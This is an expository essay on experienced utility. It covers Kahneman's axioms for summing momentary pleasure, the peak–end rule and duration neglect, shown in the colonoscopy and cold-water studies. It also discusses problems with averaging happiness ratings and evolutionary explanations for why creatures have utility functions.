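Here v is a non-decreasing function with v(0) = 0. We need it because the theorem assumes only that we can rank moments and recognise the neutral level. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, imagines an observer who judges one minute of pain at −5 to be as bad as two minutes at −3. If v leaves −3 unchanged, it must turn −5 into −6. Once the observer has made enough judgements like this, only the unit of v is arbitrary.

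The axioms also make order irrelevant. By the axiom about neutral profiles, an hour at level 5 is worth the same whether a neutral hour comes before or after it, so (0, 5) is as good as (5, 0). Monotonicity in total utility lets us add up the values of separate hours, so the total depends only on how long the person spends at each level.

Kahneman and colleagues then added a cardinality axiom. Raising instant utility by the same amount, for the same length of time, in each of two profiles must not change their order. Suppose we have two copies of the profile (4, 0). Adding 3 to the first hour of one gives (7, 0), and adding 3 to the second hour of the other gives (4, 3). The copies began equal, so they must still be equal, and an hour at 7 is worth an hour at 4 plus an hour at 3. Repeating this for other levels shows that v must be a straight line. In Theorem 2, the cardinality axiom replaces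 monotonicity in total utility, and the ranking follows the plain integral, ∫ y(t) dt.

Whether the cardinality axiom is plausible depends on how y is measured. A patient who rates pain from 0 to 10 may not mean that an hour at 8 is as bad as two hours at 4. Theorem 1 lets an observer correct the ratings with v, while Theorem 2 requires ratings that need no correction.

When the value of an experience is the sum of its moments, long pain can outweigh a brief pleasure. If ten minutes of pleasure lead to five hours of pain, the pleasure must be more than 30 times as intense as the pain, on average, to outweigh it. Kahneman and colleagues suspected that addicts who do not regret their addiction neglect how long the pleasure and pain last. The axioms also imply that extra pain can't improve an experience, a rule that many people broke in the researchers' cold-water experiment.

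They argued that all times should get equal weight because the total value of an experience doesn't depend on when anyone judges it. Discounting, in their view, takes the viewpoint of someone about to choose, to whom nearby outcomes seem more important. Derek Parfit made a related argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought that caring less about a pain because it is more than a year away is irrational in the same way.

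Mitrouchev replies that a person may have his own reasons for weighting times differently. A man whose pleasure is −2 when he gets up for work and 7 when he plays with his cat in the evening may care more about the evening. But the difference between −2 and 7 already reflects how much more he enjoys the evening. If he gives it extra weight as well, he is either counting the same enjoyment twice or valuing something other than enjoyment.

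### Shares of an hour and chances in a lottery

Skyrms and Narens point out that time can take the place of probability in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. An hour with 40 minutes at level A and 20 minutes at level B is like a lottery with a two-in-three chance of A and a one-in-three chance of B. If a person's ranking of such hours satisfies conditions like those the theory sets for rankings of lotteries, the same mathematics gives each level a number.

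Suppose a woman's best hour is a massage and her worst is a toothache. We give the massage a value of 1 and the toothache 0, then ask her how many minutes of massage, with toothache for the rest of the hour, would be as good as an hour of reading. If she says 45, reading gets 0.75. We used the same method to place Bangkok on a scale from the traveller's answers about Cardiff and Amsterdam, but with chances instead of minutes.

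The zero is still arbitrary, because it is set at the toothache, which nobody would call neutral. Comparing episodes of different lengths identifies the true zero, because extra time at the neutral level adds nothing. Suppose she finds that dozing, at 0.6, is neutral. Subtracting 0.6 from every level gives −0.6 for the toothache, 0.15 for reading and 0.4 for the massage. Eight hours of reading are then worth three hours of massage, whatever the unit.

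The method requires her to be able to compare any two mixtures, however long or finely divided, and to accept that enough time at a slight pleasure outweighs any brief delight. A very long life at level 0.1 can therefore be worth more than a short one at level 10. Skyrms and Narens think Bentham would have agreed, since he favoured contemplative pleasures partly because people can sustain them for a long time.

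It also leaves the unit of each person's pleasure arbitrary. Suppose Peter gets 5 from plan A and 4 from plan B, while Paul gets 2 and 3. Both plans total 7. If we multiply Peter's numbers by 100, plan A has the higher total, 502 to 403, although neither man feels anything different. Skyrms and Narens therefore suggest multiplying people's pleasures together. The products are 10 for A and 12 for B before the change, and 1,000 and 1,200 after it, so B ranks higher in both cases.

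Multiplying people's pleasures often favours more equal shares than adding them does. Suppose Adam and Eve split $100, and each must get at least $1. Adam gets one unit of pleasure per dollar, while Eve's pleasure equals the square root of her dollars. Giving Adam $99 produces the largest sum, but giving him about $67 produces the largest product. However, Skyrms and Narens found no sensible way to combine products when some people feel pleasure and others feel pain.

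Uncertainty creates another problem. Suppose Adam would get 1 from outcome A and 5 from outcome C, and Eve would get 5 from A and 1 from C. The product of their values is 5 in either outcome, so an even chance of A or C has an average product of 5. But each of them expects 3, so the product of their averages is 9. A planner has to decide whether to multiply before or after averaging. Multiplying before may mean overruling people who are all indifferent between two options, and multiplying after violates the independence axiom.

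Browning and Veit (2021), in *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?*, doubt that products are necessary. In a later book, Skyrms and Narens claimed that there is no fact about how one person's units compare with another's, only conventions that people could agree on. Browning and Veit reply that people's similar bodies and shared evolutionary history might provide a factual basis for comparing the intensity of their feelings. If so, scientists might one day establish a common unit, and planners could go back to sums. Scientists would have to find that unit by studying people, because it can't be derived from the axioms for one person.

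### Are moments really separable?

Kahneman and colleagues gave a counterexample to separability between activities. A man may prefer a strenuous afternoon walk to a book if he has spent the morning at his computer, but not if he has spent it playing tennis. His instant utilities might be:

| Morning | Walk in the afternoon | Book in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 6 | 3 |
| Tennis | 1 | 5 |

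No fixed values for walks and books can explain both rankings. Kahneman and colleagues answered that their axioms apply to instant utilities, which already include the effects of earlier and later activities. The walk after tennis scores 1 because his legs are tired, so we don't need to consider the tennis separately.

Mitrouchev illustrates this with a footballer called John. If John plays and then has a beer, the game has a value of 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, the beer has a value of 5 and running around on a full stomach −3, for a total of 2. Mitrouchev concludes that separability holds only when two experiences are far enough apart not to affect each other.

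This conclusion is too strong, because reordering the activities also changed the levels. The axiom concerns the same levels in a different order, such as 7 followed by 6. But the example shows that nobody can work out the value of John's day by looking up standard values for football and beer. The observer needs readings from the whole day, in the order John lived it.

Mitrouchev also discusses a thought experiment of Kahneman's in which a man wins two prizes, $500 and $10,000, and dies soon afterwards. He would enjoy the smaller prize more if it came first, so the order matters. But Kahneman saw no reason to care about the order if we know only that the man had two pleasures, one much greater than the other. Mitrouchev asks what the death adds to the argument. It removes the memories the man would otherwise have had, and these could have made the order matter later.

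A total can also be used as the value of an episode only if the readings cover everything the person feels. A patient who rates only his pain during an examination may leave out his fear of the result and his curiosity about the screen. The episode must also add the same amount to any life that contains it. A wedding brings months of anticipation and decades of memories, so the pleasure of the day itself is only part of what it adds. We could lengthen the period to include these effects, but for many events that would mean measuring the rest of the person's life.

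The philosopher David Velleman made a deeper objection in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He compared a life that begins in hardship and rises to success with one that begins well and declines. Even if the good and bad moments add up to the same total, most people would think the rising life better. Velleman argued that this is because later events change the meaning of earlier ones. In one of his examples, a person's troubled early years of marriage lead to a happy marriage with the same spouse. In another, they end in divorce, followed at once by a happy marriage to someone else. The early troubles contribute to the later happiness in the first example but are wasted in the second.

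A defender of the integral can reply that the couple who worked through their troubles will look back with more satisfaction, which raises h in later years. That may be true, but Velleman's comparison holds the momentary values equal, so someone who still prefers the rising life cares about something h can't capture. *Separability* similarly argues that someone who prefers steady pleasure to fluctuating pleasure with the same total wants steadiness as well as pleasure.

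The integral could therefore be a correct measure of how much pleasure a life contains but not of how good the life is. Kahneman lost confidence that people want what he had been measuring. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said people care more about being satisfied with the story of their lives than about how they feel from moment to moment.

### Time and risk give different scales

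Suppose a woman accepts every axiom that Kahneman and colleagues proposed, none of which involves gambles. She ranks all experiences that are sure to happen by their total pleasure, T. If T is never negative, the square root of T would give the same ranking, because it rises whenever T does. Kahneman and colleagues note that their theorems fix total utility only up to such increasing transformations, unless we also assume that the total utility of two joined profiles is the sum of their separate totals.

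If she also satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, she maximises the expected value of F(T), where F is some increasing function. She maximises V only if F is a straight line, but F could be the square root, as it was for the traveller. A certain total of 10 then has a utility of √10, about 3.16, and an even chance of 0 or 20 has an expected utility of ½ × √20, about 2.24. She takes the certain 10, although V is the same for both options. She would need about a 71 per cent chance of 20 to give up the certain 10.

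Her time scale and her risk scale are both cardinal, and she uses both correctly. The time scale measures how many minutes of one feeling she would exchange for another, and the risk scale measures what chances she would take. V averages numbers from the time scale as if they came from the risk scale.

An additional assumption would make the two scales agree. Consider two gambles over a weekend, each decided by the toss of a coin:

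| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 10 on Saturday, 10 on Sunday | 0 on Saturday, 0 on Sunday |
| One good day | 10 on Saturday, 0 on Sunday | 0 on Saturday, 10 on Sunday |

Both gambles give each day an even chance of 10. Someone who cares only about each day's chances, considered separately, must be indifferent between them. But the woman who uses square roots prefers the gamble with one good day, because its total is certain to be 10. Economists call this preference correlation aversion. Requiring indifference in all such cases, together with Theorem 2 and the axioms for lotteries, forces F to be a straight line and gives V.

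One argument for this requirement is that if Saturday's pleasure is worth the same whatever happens on Sunday, it seems odd that it should matter whether the good days come together. But separability over time doesn't settle the question, because a person could accept it for experiences that are sure to happen and still want to avoid the risk of a weekend, or a life, in which everything goes badly.

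The philosopher John Broome discussed the step from amounts to averages in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He used the name "Bernoulli's hypothesis" for the claim that one option is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives her at least as much expected good. If pleasure were a person's only good, V would be this hypothesis applied to total pleasure. Broome was inclined to accept the hypothesis, partly because our idea of how much good something does may depend on how we weigh goods under uncertainty.

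This defence helps V less. If we have no other measure of a person's good, we can define it by her choices between gambles, which makes the hypothesis true by definition. But Kahneman and colleagues already use time to fix the amounts of pleasure, so it is still an open question whether a reasonable person should maximise the average of those amounts.

A well-known argument for utilitarianism has the same gap. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences and an impartial ranking of social outcomes all satisfy the axioms for lotteries. He also assumed that society should be indifferent between two options when everyone is. He proved that the social ranking must then follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. If we also assume that society should prefer an option when some people prefer it and nobody objects, the weights are all positive, and we can choose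 units of utility that make them equal.

Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles and need not measure how well off anyone is. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a utility equal to the square root of their well-being. If both have a well-being of 10, their utilities sum to about 6.3. If Ann has 20 and Ben has nothing, the sum is about 4.5. Their total well-being is 20 in both cases, so a utilitarian who adds up well-being would be indifferent, while one who adds up Harsanyi's utilities would prefer the equal division. *Separability* adds that the units of utility are arbitrary, so Harsanyi's theorem allows one person's preferences to decide almost everything.

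Health economists use two methods to score how good life is with a medical condition. In a time trade-off, a patient might say that ten years with a bad back are as good as eight healthy years, which gives life with a bad back a score of 0.8. In a standard gamble, he considers an operation that would either give him ten healthy years or kill him at once. If he maximised expected total pleasure, and his answers reflected only pleasure, he would accept the operation when its chance of success was above 80 per cent. If he instead maximised the expected square root of total pleasure, he would require a chance of about 89 per cent, which would give his condition a score of 0.89.

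Standard gambles usually give higher scores than time trade-offs, as Han Bleichrodt discussed in *A New Explanation for the Difference between Time Trade-Off Utilities and Standard Gamble Utilities* (2002). This doesn't prove that people use a curved F. Patients may give certainty extra weight, as Kahneman and Tversky found in choices about money, which would raise their standard gamble scores. They may also discount the distant years they offer to give up, which would lower their time trade-off scores.

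## Can momentary pleasure be measured, and do people choose to maximise it?

Calculating V requires measuring how a person feels at each moment, in numbers that can meaningfully be added. Edgeworth could only imagine an instrument that would supply them. Psychologists now collect such numbers, mostly by asking people how they feel at the time, and have used them to test whether people choose the experiences with the least pain.

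### Readings from moment to moment

The nearest thing to Edgeworth's instrument is a knob or slider that a person moves as her feelings change. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had students turn a knob that lit up to 14 red lights to show how much discomfort they felt. A computer read the knob five times a second and stored the average for each second.

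Adding up these readings assumes that each extra light means the same increase in discomfort, and that no red lights means no discomfort. The knob also doesn't record any pleasure the student feels at the same time. Giving ratings might change how people feel, though Kahneman and colleagues report that in several studies it made little or no difference to how people judged the episode afterwards.

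People can't rate their feelings continuously for a month, so researchers who study everyday life use experience sampling, prompting people at random times to say how they feel. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) combined four such studies, with 1,889 participants in Germany and Poland. For four weeks, participants received four or five prompts a day and rated how much they agreed that they felt happy. They gave 131,575 sets of answers.

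A person's average answer estimates their average feeling during the hours the prompts cover. Most participants received prompts only between 9 am and 6 pm, so their averages leave out the evenings. The scale, which ran from 1 ("do not agree at all") to 6 ("agree completely"), also had no neutral point, so a 1 could come from someone who felt nothing in particular or from someone in despair. Such ratings can help us compare two weeks, but not determine whether an extra hour at level 2 would add to a person's total pleasure or reduce it.

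In 2004 Kahneman, the economist Alan Krueger and three colleagues introduced a cheaper method called day reconstruction and tried it on 909 working women in Texas. Each woman divided the previous day into episodes and noted when each began and ended. For each episode, she recorded what she was doing, who was with her, and how strongly she had felt each of several emotions on a scale from 0 to 6. Researchers can then weight the ratings by the length of each episode. But the method relies on people's memory of yesterday, so it loses part of the advantage of asking them at the time.

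Kahneman and Krueger later proposed measuring the share of the day a person spends in unpleasant episodes, meaning those in which their strongest feeling is negative. A woman with two unpleasant hours out of sixteen scores 12.5 per cent. She only has to rank her feelings within each episode, so it doesn't matter whether her rating of 4 means the same as another woman's. However, an hour of mild boredom counts as much as an hour of agony.

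### Bodies and brains

Kahneman and colleagues suggested adding physiological evidence, such as precise measurements of facial expressions, to people's own reports. This evidence agrees only imperfectly with the reports, so the researchers proposed using what the different measures have in common as evidence of instant utility.

They also argued that pleasure is no more private than loudness or warmth, which psychologists already measure. If s is the strength of a stimulus, the intensity that people report is often close to:

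k × sᵇ

Here k and b are constants, and b differs from one sense to another. If b is 2, for example, doubling the stimulus quadruples the reported intensity. The curve for the pleasantness of sugar solutions looks similar from person to person, and so does the curve for the pain of electric shocks. This shows that people use numbers in an orderly way, but not that a shock with four times the rating hurts four times as much. The formula relates the stimulus to the number a person gives, and those numbers could be just as orderly if they exaggerated the differences between strong pains.

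A brain scan has the same limitation, because researchers need people's reports to learn which signals go with pleasure. Robb Rutledge and colleagues combined the two in *A Computational and Neural Model of Momentary Subjective Well-Being* (2014). They had 26 people choose repeatedly between a certain sum of money and a gamble. After every few choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The model that fitted their ratings was:

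Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) Cⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) Eⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) Rⱼ

The sums run over all the choices j up to the present one, t. C is the guaranteed amount, if the person took it. If they gambled, E is the gamble's average payoff and R is what they got minus that average. The w's are weights, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older events count for less.

Suppose w₁ and w₂ are 1 and w₃ is 2. A certain £10 raises happiness by 10. Winning £10 in a gamble with an even chance of £10 or nothing raises it by 5 + 2 × 5 = 15. But getting £10 in a gamble with an even chance of £10 or £30 raises it by 20 − 2 × 10 = 0, because the person expected more. If γ is 0.5, the increase of 15 falls to 7.5 by the next choice and 3.75 by the one after.

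Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern in 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones. In the laboratory, activity in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain involved in learning about rewards, helped predict how happy people said they were. V can accommodate these results, since x(t) includes a person's expectations. But the results mean that nobody can work out how much pleasure £10 brings without knowing what the person expected.

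The model treats equal distances on the slider as equal differences in happiness. The constant w₀ depends on where the slider starts, so it doesn't identify a neutral feeling. The model describes how people feel for a few minutes after winning or losing small amounts of money, and the same formula may not apply to friendship or bereavement.

### What people remember of an episode

Records of how people felt during an experience can be compared with what they say about it later. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) use a course of painful daily injections to illustrate how the two ought to be related. If the difference between nine injections and seven is simply the pain of two injections, then total suffering is the sum of the pain of each one. Even someone who rejects the sum would probably accept a weaker principle, which Fredrickson and Kahneman call temporal monotonicity: adding moments of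 misery makes an experience worse, and adding moments of pleasure makes it better.

People's judgements often violate this principle. In a 1992 study by Carol Varey and Kahneman, people saw ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to loud drilling. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less bad than the series 2, 5, 8, although it includes five more minutes of discomfort. If each rating covers five minutes, the longer series totals 95 and the shorter one 75.

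Kahneman and his co-authors explain this with the peak–end rule, which says that people judge an episode by the average of its most intense moment and its last. The series 2, 5, 8 peaks and ends at 8, so it scores 8. The longer series peaks at 8 but ends at 4, so it scores 6. In Varey and Kahneman's study, the peak and the end accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in people's judgements, and adding duration accounted for only another 3 per cent. The tendency to give duration so little weight is called duration neglect.

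Fredrickson and Kahneman tested the rule on people's own experiences. Participants watched sixteen short, plotless films, half of them pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and another of about two minutes. Participants moved a sliding knob to show how they felt while watching, then rated their overall pleasure or discomfort. These ratings had a correlation with the peak–end average of .77 for pleasant films and .69 for unpleasant ones. With the peak–end average held constant, their correlations with duration were .06 and −.02, respectively.

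Some participants might have thought that "overall" meant their strongest feeling, so in a second experiment the researchers asked people to help choose clips for a videotape. For the unpleasant tape, they had to keep the total unpleasantness for viewers as low as possible. Participants still ranked the clips without regard to how long they lasted.

Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in a Toronto hospital among patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Patients rated their pain every minute and later rated the total pain. The examinations lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but the later ratings had a correlation of only .03 with duration, compared with .67 with the peak–end average. The doctors seem to have judged similarly, since their views on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic had a correlation of .05 with duration.

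For 53 other patients, an observer estimated the pain every minute instead. The observer's peak–end average correlated at .71 with the patients' own later judgements, which Kahneman and colleagues took as evidence that people share a scale. If every patient had used the numbers differently, the correlation would probably have been lower. But the observer could see only how patients behaved, and a stoical patient may grimace less and give a lower rating than another patient in the same pain.

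### A better ending for patients

If people remember an examination by its worst and last moments, doctors could improve the memory by adding a milder ending. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested this on 682 patients. Once the camera was fully inserted, the staff opened a sealed envelope that assigned the patient to an ordinary or a modified examination. In the modified version, the doctor left the tip of the camera in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The patients didn't know which version they were having.

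| | Ordinary | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 27 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Worst pain, from 0 to 10 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort, from 0 to 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The patients who had the modified examination remembered it as less unpleasant, as the rule predicts. But a mild extra minute also lowers the average pain of the whole examination, so the trial can't show whether the ending itself made the difference. Average pain correlated more strongly with remembered discomfort (.56) than the worst pain (.44), the final pain (.33) or duration (.10) did separately.

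The effect on behaviour is less certain. The difference between 48 and 53 per cent could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for the patients' medical history, their reasons for the examination and its findings, Redelmeier and colleagues estimated that the modification raised the odds of returning by 41 per cent, but the plausible range was 2 to 96 per cent.

Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asked whether doctors should prolong pain in this way, given that it causes more pain but leaves patients with a better memory. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argued that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma. Doctors could use V to decide, since it includes the pain of the extra minute, any distress the patient is spared when she remembers or dreads the examination, and any illness she avoids by coming back. If the extra minute hurts only slightly and many patients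 return because of it, V could be higher for the longer examination.

### Choosing more pain

To test whether misremembering an experience leads people to choose badly, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students at the University of California choose which of two trials to repeat. In the short trial, a student held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he held his other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to about 15 °C. Half the students had the long trial first.

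The long trial contained the same minute of pain as the short one, and average discomfort after 60 seconds was nearly identical, at 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. The long trial's extra 30 seconds hurt less but were still unpleasant. Even so, 22 of the 32 students (69 per cent) chose to repeat the long trial.

The students' discomfort readings help explain why. For 21 students, discomfort fell by at least two points as the water warmed, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4. If we take 8.5 as the peak in both trials, the peak–end rule gives 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one. Seventeen of these students chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no improvement, so the rule gives both trials about the same score. Five of them chose the long trial.

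Choosing the long trial violates dominance, the rule that one shouldn't choose an option that is worse in some way and better in none. The short trial offered the same minute of pain followed by a warm towel. The long trial has lower total pleasure on any scale that counts its extra 30 seconds as unpleasant, even if the lights don't mark equal steps of discomfort. Students who were minimising their total pain would not have chosen it.

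The participants don't seem to have chosen the long trial because they enjoyed the warming water or wanted to test their endurance. None of them described the last 30 seconds as pleasant, all of them took their hands out quickly when they were allowed to, and they felt more relief after the short trial. Another 37 people did the experiment without rating their pain during the trials, and 24 of them chose the long trial, so turning the rating knob doesn't explain the result either.

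Most students wrongly said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. Seventeen of the 32 correctly said that it had lasted longer, but knowing this had little effect on their choices. One muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense".

The man with two toasters makes a similar mistake because he forgets the shock, whereas the students remembered their pain but remembered the worse trial more favourably. Their decision utility matched their remembered utility instead of their experienced utility. Because the researchers measured discomfort separately from choice, they could show that the students had failed to minimise it. If we had inferred their discomfort from their choices, we would have concluded that the long trial hurt less.

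### How general are these mistakes?

Kahneman and colleagues point out that all these episodes were short, the people in them were passive, and none mixed pleasure with pain. They also report that people who see records of the discomfort in a long and a short trial side by side almost always choose the short one, though most people follow the peak–end rule when they judge such records one at a time. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues doubted that any student would have kept his hand in the water if offered a towel after 60 seconds.

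A weaker version of psychological hedonism could still be true. People may want to minimise their pain but fail because they choose by comparing memories that leave out how long the pain lasted. The cold-water experiment is strong evidence that people fail to maximise V, but much weaker evidence that they aren't trying to.

Experience doesn't always correct the mistake. In an experiment with unpleasant sounds, people preferred hearing ten seconds at 78 decibels followed by four seconds at 66 decibels to hearing the ten seconds alone, and the preference persisted over ten decisions. Medical Xpress' *'Happy ending effect' can bias future decisions, say scientists* (2020) describes a University of Cambridge study in which volunteers watched coins fall from two pots and then chose a pot. The prize was money, so they had no reason to care about the order of the coins, but they tended to undervalue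 a pot if its coins got smaller towards the end. Scans linked the pot's overall value to activity in the amygdala, and the penalty for a poor ending to activity in the anterior insula.

The peak–end rule has not held in every setting. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) tried to replicate an earlier finding that people are less pleased with a very desirable gift followed by a less desirable one than with the first gift alone. In three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97, neither children nor adults showed the effect. Getting two small presents is much simpler than undergoing a painful examination, and people can easily see that an extra present is a gain.

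*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from earlier studies. The average of the peak and end feelings had a correlation of .58 with people's later judgements, and duration had almost no effect. But the average feeling over the whole episode predicted those judgements about as well as the peak and end did. This is a problem for the peak–end rule, since an episode with a high peak and a good ending usually has a high average too. To separate these effects, researchers have to check whether the peak and end still predict judgements among people with the same overall average.

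Scharbert and colleagues used their four weeks of ratings to predict how far people later agreed with the statement "In general, I feel happy". The average of a person's ratings mattered most. If two people's averages differed by one standard deviation, their answers differed by about 0.5 standard deviations, compared with about 0.13 for the happiest moment and 0.14 for the last one. When the researchers instead asked people to estimate their average rating, single moments made no detectable difference, though people whose best day or week had been especially happy still gave higher estimates.

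So a person's memory can be a fair guide to her average feeling, at least if someone asks her for it directly. Computing V requires a total, however. Kahneman and colleagues suggested asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how they felt on average, then multiplying the two answers. The recent findings give this suggestion some support. People's estimates had a correlation of .74 with their true averages, but they remembered being happier, more anxious and more stressed than they had said they were at the time.

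People seem to neglect duration even when they judge a whole life. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* reports that participants rated a wonderful life that ended suddenly above the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. They also rated a terrible life as better when it had extra years that were bad but less terrible. Participants were reading about these lives, so failing memory cannot explain their answers. They may have neglected the extra years, as people do with films, or they may have thought that the shape of a life matters as well as its total pleasure.

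### Can we average happiness ratings?

Economists have used surveys to study whether richer people or married people are happier on average. Respondents usually choose an answer such as "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that such answers almost never determine which of two groups is happier on average.

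Suppose everyone in group A has a happiness of 5, while half of group B are at 1 and the other half are at 8. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so A seems happier. But if the numbers only rank people's feelings, we could equally use their squares. The averages are then 25 for A and 32.5 for B, so B seems happier. The same problem arose with one person's ratings in the choice between tea and sailing.

Survey researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve within each group. This doesn't help unless both groups' happiness is equally spread out. Let μ be a group's average and σ its standard deviation. If we replace each person's happiness h with eʰ, which keeps everyone in the same order, the new average is:

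e^(μ + σ²/2)

Suppose happiness is normally distributed in two groups, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in group A, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in group B. A has the higher average. If we change the scale by replacing each value x with eˣ, A's average becomes about 4.5 and B's about 6.9. Bond and Lang examined nine well-known areas of happiness research and found that they could reverse the standard results with changes of scale they considered plausible.

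A group can have more people choose the top answer in a happiness survey and still be less happy on average. Suppose 40 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B say they are "very happy", and everyone else says "pretty happy". B could still be happier on average if its very happy people are ecstatic, while those in A are only just happy enough to choose that answer.

Some defenders of happiness research reply that a reversal may be possible but unlikely. Squaring the numbers in the example makes the step from 7 to 8 five times as large as the step from 1 to 2, and researchers can ask whether people use the scale that way. Others avoid averages. Le-Yu Chen and colleagues proposed comparing medians, because the person in the middle of a group stays in the middle however we stretch the scale. Medians can answer some questions about groups, but V requires totals, which can't be calculated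 from medians.

In *Happy Times* (2023), Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer used response times as further evidence of how happy people are. They assumed that a person answers faster when her happiness is far from the border between two answers. Someone who is ecstatic should choose "very happy" more quickly than someone who is only just very happy, so response times can distinguish between people who give the same answer. In their online survey, Liu and Netzer found results broadly consistent with the usual methods, but they rejected the standard assumptions in some cases.

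In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald tested whether people's ratings of their feelings predict what they do, using surveys that had followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for many years. People who gave lower ratings to their jobs, partners or neighbourhoods were more likely to leave them later, and the chance of leaving rose by a fairly similar amount with each step down the scale. A single rating also predicted these actions better than a set of economic and social facts about the person did.

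This is good evidence that the ratings carry information, but weaker evidence that each step on the scale is an equal step in feeling. The chance of leaving a job might not rise in proportion to how unhappy the job makes someone. The ratings were also of satisfaction, not momentary pleasure, and people may leave a job because of how they remember it. The cold-water experiment shows that a memory can predict a choice well even when it misrepresents the experience.

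People may also use the same scale differently. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), asked questions that should have the same answer for everyone. Differences in the answers show how people use the scale, and researchers can adjust happiness ratings accordingly. This changed the results in some cases. The adjustment corrects for a habit of choosing high or low numbers, but only if people use the scale for feelings in much the same way as for other things.

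Even perfectly consistent ratings might not put pleasure and pain on one scale. Kahneman and colleagues treat them as scales that meet at a neutral point, but scales can have the same zero and different units, as on a map that gives heights above sea level in metres and depths in fathoms. Suppose a woman has two hours of pleasure rated 4 and one hour of pain rated 6. If the units are equal, her total is 8 − 6 = 2. If one unit of pain is as bad as two units of pleasure are good, her total is 8 − 12 = −4.

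Knutsson (2016) doubts that there is a fact about which of these totals is right. He is mainly concerned with adding up happiness and suffering across individuals, but the same doubt applies to this woman's afternoon. He suspects that when we say a pain is greater than a pleasure, we are partly expressing how bad we think the pain is. Parfit suggested that a pleasure is greater than a pain if the nature of the two experiences gives us reason to choose both over neither, as when a climber puts up with intense cold to see a sublime view. On that account, we have to judge whether the view is worth the cold before we can work out the climber's total, so we can't use the total to decide whether the climb was worth it.

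## Would evolution give a creature such a function?

Newborn babies like sugar and dislike bitter tastes before they could have learned which foods are good for them. The usual explanation is that ancestors who liked nourishing food and disliked poisons left more descendants. Edgeworth used evolution to rank people's capacities for pleasure, but several economists have since asked the more basic question of why natural selection would produce creatures that choose by how good things feel, and whether those feelings would add up to anything worth maximising.

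### Why not inherit the right responses?

A frog can snap at anything small that moves without comparing it with other meals. Fixed responses like this fail when circumstances change faster than genes can. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that utility functions evolved to deal with novel and complex choices. Over many generations, natural selection can give a creature a liking for food, but only the individual creature knows where to find food today. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, give this as the reason people care about food for its own sake and not only about having children.

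A utility function also needs less information than a set of fixed responses. A creature that might have to choose between any two of 100 meals could face 4,950 different pairs. Fixed responses would require an instruction for each pair, whereas a utility function needs only 100 numbers and a way to compare them. If the numbers depend on features such as sweetness, the creature can even score a fruit that none of its ancestors ate.

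A creature has too few offspring to learn much about what to eat by seeing how many each diet produces. In an example from Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, option A gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B has these probabilities reversed. Suppose a creature tries each option once, then commits to the one that gave more offspring, tossing a coin if they tied. It commits to A only two times in three, whereas a creature that inherits a liking for A always chooses it.

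In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) considers a creature that repeatedly chooses between gambles with unknown odds. If its utility function reflects how fast it will produce offspring, a simple rule of thumb lets it adapt quickly to any odds. Conversely, any rule that does best for all possible odds must produce choices that fit this utility function.

This argument supports decision utility only in the "as if" sense. The creature need not feel anything, and the argument doesn't involve adding up pleasant moments. Robson connects utility with feeling by citing an experiment by Antoine Bechara and colleagues in which people chose cards from four decks. Two decks paid well but sometimes brought very large losses, so they lost money on average. Healthy participants began to avoid these decks before they could explain why, and changes in their skin's electrical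 conductance suggested an emotional reaction. People with damage to part of the frontal lobes had no such reaction, and kept choosing the bad decks even after they understood the odds. Feelings therefore seem to help people choose, but a warning feeling about a deck is not a sum of pleasure over time.

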